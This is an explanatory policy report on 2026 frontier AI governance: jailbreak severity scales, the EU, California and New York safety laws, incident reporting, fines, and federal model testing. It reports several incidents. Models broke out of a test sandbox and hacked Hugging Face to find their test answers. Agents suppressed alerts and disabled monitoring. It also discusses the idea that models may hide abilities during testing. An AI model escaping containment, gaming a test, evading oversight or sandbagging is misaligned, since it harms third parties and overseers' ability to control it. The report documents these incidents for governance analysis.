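Government oversight was still taking shape. Trump was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force may oversee the accord. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

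### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The companies' most detailed attempt at a shared standard concerns jailbreaks. It followed a dispute over one jailbreak that led the US government to impose export controls, which kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using powerful models in cyber defence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the draft was based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

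The draft has four criteria for assessing jailbreaks. Two of them, capability gain and breadth, describe what an attacker gets from a jailbreak. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how soon it could cause harm. The draft illustrates the criteria with two hypothetical cases.

In one case, a specialist spends two days getting a model to point out one flaw in an old program, and reports the method only to the developer. In another, someone posts a prompt on a public website that makes a model carry out many kinds of attack work, each of which would take an expert weeks.

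| Criterion | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Low: free scanners find the same flaw | High: it greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: for how many distinct offensive tasks does it work? | Low: one | High: many |
| Ease of weaponization: how much human effort does an attack take? | Low: two days of skilled work and many retries | High: it works first time |
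| Discoverability: how easily can someone obtain the technique? | Low: only the specialist and the developer know it | High: anyone can find it online |

The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. The first case belongs at or near the bottom and the second at or near the top.

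Mixed cases are harder because the result depends on how the four scores are combined. If each criterion were scored from 0 to 3 and the scores averaged, a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak that provides nothing beyond free tools would get 2.25 (0, 3, 3 and 3). A little-known, laborious and narrow one that helps an attacker a great deal would get 1.5 (3, 1, 1 and 1). Averaging would rank the harmless jailbreak above the dangerous one. Anthropic's draft avoids this by making capability gain a condition. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs.

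Scores can also change with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that could find it would have given attackers a major advantage before the flaw was publicly disclosed, but would give them none now because ordinary scanners can also find it. Discoverability, by contrast, can rise suddenly if someone publishes a technique. A developer that scores a jailbreak only once will therefore eventually be relying on a wrong score.

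The moving comparison makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since engineers gain little by rushing to block something that any free tool can do, but it would be dangerous as a safety baseline. If a few developers release capable models with poor safeguards, those models become part of what is "widely available", and every other developer can then rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor. OpenAI's biology threshold doesn't have this weakness because its comparison is fixed at 2021.

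For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

A severity scale is of little use if nobody reports jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's programme because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing, and may warn other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks, not those that concern biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether.

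In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It too resembles the scoring system for software flaws, and it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal probably grew out of the draft by the four companies named in the June announcement, since three of them were founders of the forum. If so, one company's idea became an industry proposal in a little over four months. Its effect will depend on how many developers adopt it and whether they score their own jailbreaks honestly.

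### Who writes the rules and who judges compliance

Speed is an advantage of this arrangement. Anthropic announced the draft framework 18 days after losing its model to the export controls. By then it had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, though it refused harmless coding requests more often. A regulator would have struggled to design the filter, because the work requires detailed knowledge of the model and of what its ordinary users ask for.

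However, the same company writes the standard, judges its own compliance, and can change the standard alone. Suppose a model's results on biology tests are unclear a week before a planned launch. Employees must decide whether the help the model gives novices is "meaningful". If they decide it is, the launch is delayed unless managers rewrite the threshold. Everyone making these decisions works for a company that gains from launching on time, and under that pressure even honest people may resolve each doubt in favour of launching. Under the September accord, an outsider takes part in the judging, but the company still writes and revises the standard itself.

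*Common Elements* illustrates how much discretion companies have, since those that agree on a danger set different thresholds for it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal oversight, objects that a handful of powerful developers write their own safeguards with virtually no oversight. It contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which are sorted into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the proposal, federal agencies would publish a similar scale for AI within six months. A common scale would determine whether the imagined model that helps someone make a weapon but not spread it counts as dangerous, a question OpenAI and Microsoft can now answer differently.

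Other critics doubt that better standards are enough. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

The industry's defenders reply that outsiders can't easily do the job. Trump made this argument for the companies, saying it was "very hard" for somebody from outside to get into such complex models. This is a fair point about designing tests and filters but a weaker one about judging the results, because an outside expert can see that a model helped novices in a trial without knowing how to build one.

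The companies' reply is more modest, and treats their standards as a starting point for law. Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this is a start". Anthropic wants a shared voluntary standard to lead to strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules lists the voluntary commitments among the building blocks, and acknowledges that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on emerging industry practices while keeping authority over the requirements.

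Anyone who replies this way concedes the critics' main point, that a company shouldn't be the final judge of its own safety. Companies still keep a good deal of influence, because whoever writes the first draft chooses the definitions that lawmakers start from. For example, if a legislature copied the jailbreak scale's moving comparison into a legal threshold, one developer's careless release would lower the legal standard for all the others.

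## How laws in Europe, California and New York set and enforce standards

Lawmakers have begun to turn company safety policies into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of powerful models, who can use the Code of Practice to comply. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these laws all require developers to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish or file an account of how they do so. The laws differ more in which models they cover, how fast developers must report incidents and how large the penalties are.

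### Europe's duties for powerful models

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign ones. Its basic duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy, begin at about 10²³ training operations. At 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against intruders. The European AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can also move a model below that threshold into this higher tier. It could do so for a model like o1-mini, whose coding skill was out of proportion to the computing power used to train it.

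The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so it covers more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and only three trained with more than 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). The true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

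Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for withholding documents or blocking access to a model, as well as for breaching the main duties. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

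### An optional code for a binding duty

The Act describes the four duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

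A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets the four duties, while a developer that hasn't signed must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each test a new model without outside help. The signatory must show that one of the Code's two exceptions applies. The non-signatory can't rely on those exceptions, so it must make its own case that its in-house tests satisfied the Act. The Commission also warned that it might ask non-signatories for more information.

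Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Because that chapter is the one relevant to dual-use capabilities, Meta was the main American developer that had not accepted the Code's rules on them. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

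### How California makes a company keep its own policy

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

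In California, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or the strength of the safeguards, but it penalises any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". For example, OpenAI has a rule that a model rated High needs safeguards before release. It could once break that rule without legal penalty, but since January 2026 it can be penalised up to $1 million for doing so.

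Under California's SB 53, a company can still change the promises in its safety policy. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so on a literal reading it could weaken the policy, release a model and publish the change afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it. The law may also encourage companies to write vague promises, which are harder to break, because the state can enforce only what a company has written.

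The law limits what the framework has to address by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting criminally or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid in which a human hacker directs the model seems to fall outside that wording. This gap is surprising in a law about dual-use capabilities, because human-directed hacking is the most familiar form of cyber misuse.

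The drafters handled comparisons with public information better. They excluded risks from information that anyone can find in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". One developer's careless release therefore doesn't lower the legal standard for its rivals, although it could under the draft jailbreak scale.

Three further duties give outsiders something to check:

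- Before or at the release of a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. These summaries stay confidential.
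- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses a statement made reasonably and in good faith.

Whistleblowers matter under such a law because many breaches would be visible only from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.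 The new protection doesn't cover staff in unrelated jobs or disclosures to the press, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

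### New York adds a regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that replaced most of it with language close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law and makes a company's own framework enforceable in the same way, but requires the company to describe its practices "in detail".

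The larger difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which has led in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will have broad power to write rules, which SB 53 does not give its California counterpart. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the department may consider requiring more reports or publications, so New York could tighten its standard without a new statute.

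New York's legislature removed an early requirement for outside audits, and CSIS criticises it for dropping whistleblower protections. Illinois, the third state to enact a frontier AI law, kept mandatory outside evaluation.

### When a developer must report an incident

| Rules | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
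| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from when the developer knows of it or has good reason to believe it happened | Department of Financial Services |
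| California and New York | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

New York's deadline is a fifth of California's, but the two states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

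California's definition of a critical safety incident was broader until late amendments restricted some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, neither California nor New York would require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, a warning would be most useful in the days after such a theft.

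### What the largest fines would cost

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, which is about $95,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million each | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
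| EU | $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) | 3% | 11 days |

California would need to prove 1,500 violations, each penalised at the maximum, to match the EU's ceiling. In the worked example of the compliance inequality, a company would keep a costly safeguard only if it expected a penalty of at least $20 million for dropping it. Under SB 53, a penalty that large would require 20 violations, even if the company were certain to lose in court. The same late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the analysis for the California Legislature, and two violations would have been enough at the old maximum.

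SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. A court might treat a month without a required safeguard as one violation or as several, so the total penalty is hard to predict. For a company of this size, though, the penalty for breaking its framework is likely to matter less than the publicity and legal costs of a lawsuit and the internal documents it could expose.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the High category for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's policy required special safeguards for such a model in case it acted deceptively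 or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has been made public.

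Under SB 53, a court could decide what OpenAI's policy means in a dispute that would previously have been about whether the company had kept its word. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may help OpenAI less than it seems, since it covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. But the dispute also shows a weakness in enforcing a text that the defendant wrote. OpenAI chose the wording, interpreted it when releasing the model, and designed the tests that put the model outside the rule.

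### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the answers to their test might be on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

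KQED concluded that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was killed or hurt, the damage was far from catastrophic, and the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The last reason is doubtful, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. If the models deceived OpenAI as they escaped, and their conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the law could have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody has yet tested that reading in court.

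OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta named Anthropic as another company under close scrutiny, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

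On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are general laws that predate any rule on frontier AI. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, after publicly disclosing only 27.

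*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That incident is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack is, because it happened outside a test.

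The older laws let the state seek a court order to change how OpenAI works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. Bonta is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. With a million such people, the maximum for one defendant would be $2.5 billion, more than the EU could fine the imagined company above.

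Private groups have used the same statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses of violating it. The groups want court orders rather than money. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek. Both cases are at an early stage, so the companies have not yet had to pay or change anything under a court order.

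### Can laws keep up, and at what cost?

Critics of binding rules expect them to become outdated, and the fixed definitions in California's SB 53 support that view. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law still covers the right models and companies, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In July 2026 the Hugging Face attack showed how narrow the law's reporting duty is. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. The EU and New York have partly avoided the problem of outdated law by letting an agency designate models or write rules.

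The technical content can change much faster because companies set it in their own policies, but a developer can weaken its policy as quickly as improve it.

The case that compliance costs too much is weaker for these laws than for many others. The American statutes reserve their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and let them put the required information in the technical reports they already publish with new models. Leading developers already do much of the rest. Industry was split over SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. The European duties may burden smaller companies more, because the threshold there depends on computing power rather than revenue.

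The laws' low cost was partly a concession to get them passed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice became law.

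### The dispute over differing state rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with that goal. A company that must follow dozens of conflicting rules may spend money on lawyers instead of safety, and a state has no obvious reason to regulate a model trained elsewhere and sold nationwide.

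So far, the frontier AI laws conflict very little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. An outside evaluation done for Illinois would satisfy the other two states, which don't require one but do ask developers to disclose whether one took place. California and New York can also each accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own.

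State laws could still diverge further. New York's new office can add requirements that California lacks, and other states are considering bills with different thresholds. Michigan's bill, for example, would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing. Conflict between state laws is therefore a more convincing worry about the future than about the laws now in force. Whether a federal bill should override state laws depends on what would replace them.

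### Standards that developers still write

The most serious complaint about these laws is that they require developers to be honest about safety but don't require enough safety. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says that no law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as a duty to adopt a safety plan of your choice and not lie about it. Both are broadly right about California and New York, but ARI's claim goes too far for Europe, where the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and the Commission can demand more if it finds their measures inadequate.

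Singer and colleagues defend the American design as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them choose their methods, requires them to show evidence and uses what it learns to write better rules later. That is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which safeguards work best, but verification is the least developed part of California's system. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries but has no power to test models. The Attorney General can investigate, but that work will usually start after something has gone wrong. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the Attorney General plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

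Disclosure also has a limit that better staffing won't remove. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works well when a company is hiding something an expert could understand, such as the formula in a sentencing tool, but less well when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on six cases rated by one analyst. If a model concealed a dangerous ability during testing, its developer could publish the full results in good faith and comply with SB 53, and neither the developer nor the state would know about the ability.

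## How governments and outside evaluators get to test models

No US federal law entitles officials to test a frontier model before its release, so they have to ask the developer. Private evaluators usually have to ask too. The developer and the testers negotiate what the testers will see and what they may publish, and the developer can refuse to sign an agreement.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's testers

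The main federal office for testing commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people still call it CAISI.

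CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

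Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filters block 50 of those 60. Someone testing the commercial version would count 10 successes and might underestimate the model's hacking ability. With the filters off, the tester would count 60, and could then test separately how many of the 50 blocked tasks a jailbreak recovers.

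CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The taskforce has not disclosed which tests it uses. CAISI's public evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gives some idea of its unclassified testing. The evaluation combined nine widely used public benchmarks with an internal test of whether a model can translate command-line tools from one programming language to another.

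Developers receive the findings but don't have to act on them, since the agreements aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some before a model's release and others after. That total doesn't measure how often companies changed a model because of CAISI's findings.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI showed the government its plans and the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models before launch. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the models to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. None of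 these statements explained what officials had tested or found, so outsiders could not tell whether the delay had made anyone safer.

### CAISI's public reports

CAISI and its predecessor published some results for a time. In June 2026, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work should be public.

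Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had expertise the government needed, but argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help an attacker, so it is sensible to hold some results back. But that risk would more easily justify removing certain passages than withholding whole reports.

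The pause was not total, as NIST's list of publications since June includes assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so officials can test it without an agreement with its developer or a duty of confidentiality. As a result, Americans can read their government's assessments of some Chinese models but not of the American models they are more likely to use.

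Khanna (2026) also complained about turnover at CAISI. One leader lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements from public view, which would make it harder to check what the companies had agreed to. CAISI still publishes on methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift.

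### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The June order set up a second route for testing, limited to cyber capabilities. Under section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer that chooses to take part would go through these steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA sets the threshold, using a classified test and consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
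2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a preview before public release. The order sets no minimum for this period or for the time between partner access and public sale. A developer could give the government access for five days, release the model to its partners on the sixth and open it to everyone on the seventh, and still comply. It would also not have to fix any problems the officials found.

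The order covers fewer risks than CAISI, the NIST office with the testing agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives that office the lead on unclassified evaluations, including those for biological and chemical risks. Under the order, a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work under the order, and NIST has only a consulting role. Because the cyber threshold is secret, a developer can't work out alone whether its model is covered.

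The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer worried about leaks would have to rely on whatever separate agreement it signed.

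Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under section 3, but not under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

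### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had finished by the 1 August deadline. Three sources then told Axios that the government did not plan to release the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that invited companies received staff-level briefings on 4 August, while others still did not know what the framework contained.

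Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. However, people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Both accounts could be right if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to follow the evaluations already under way, and noted that a company outside the briefings would struggle to decide whether to join.

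The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies, and sued four federal bodies on 1 September to get them. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the framework covers models whose developers don't release their code. If so, open-weight models fall outside it, although Axios's sources said open-source models came up at the August briefing.

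Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested models jointly with its American counterpart and could lose early access to American models if sharing were banned. Conner, a critic who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, regards the arrangement as licensing in practice, because companies have seen what the government can do to a developer that displeases it.

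### Compulsory reporting under the 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from AI developers, rather than invite them to hand over models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand records and take sworn testimony when assessing the industries that support national defence.

The order set reporting thresholds for hardware as well as for individual models. Owners had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast links between its machines. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which a developer had to report a model. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days. The government could therefore learn who had the means to train a reportable model before anyone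 had trained one. The thresholds were provisional, and the commerce secretary could replace them as the technology changed.

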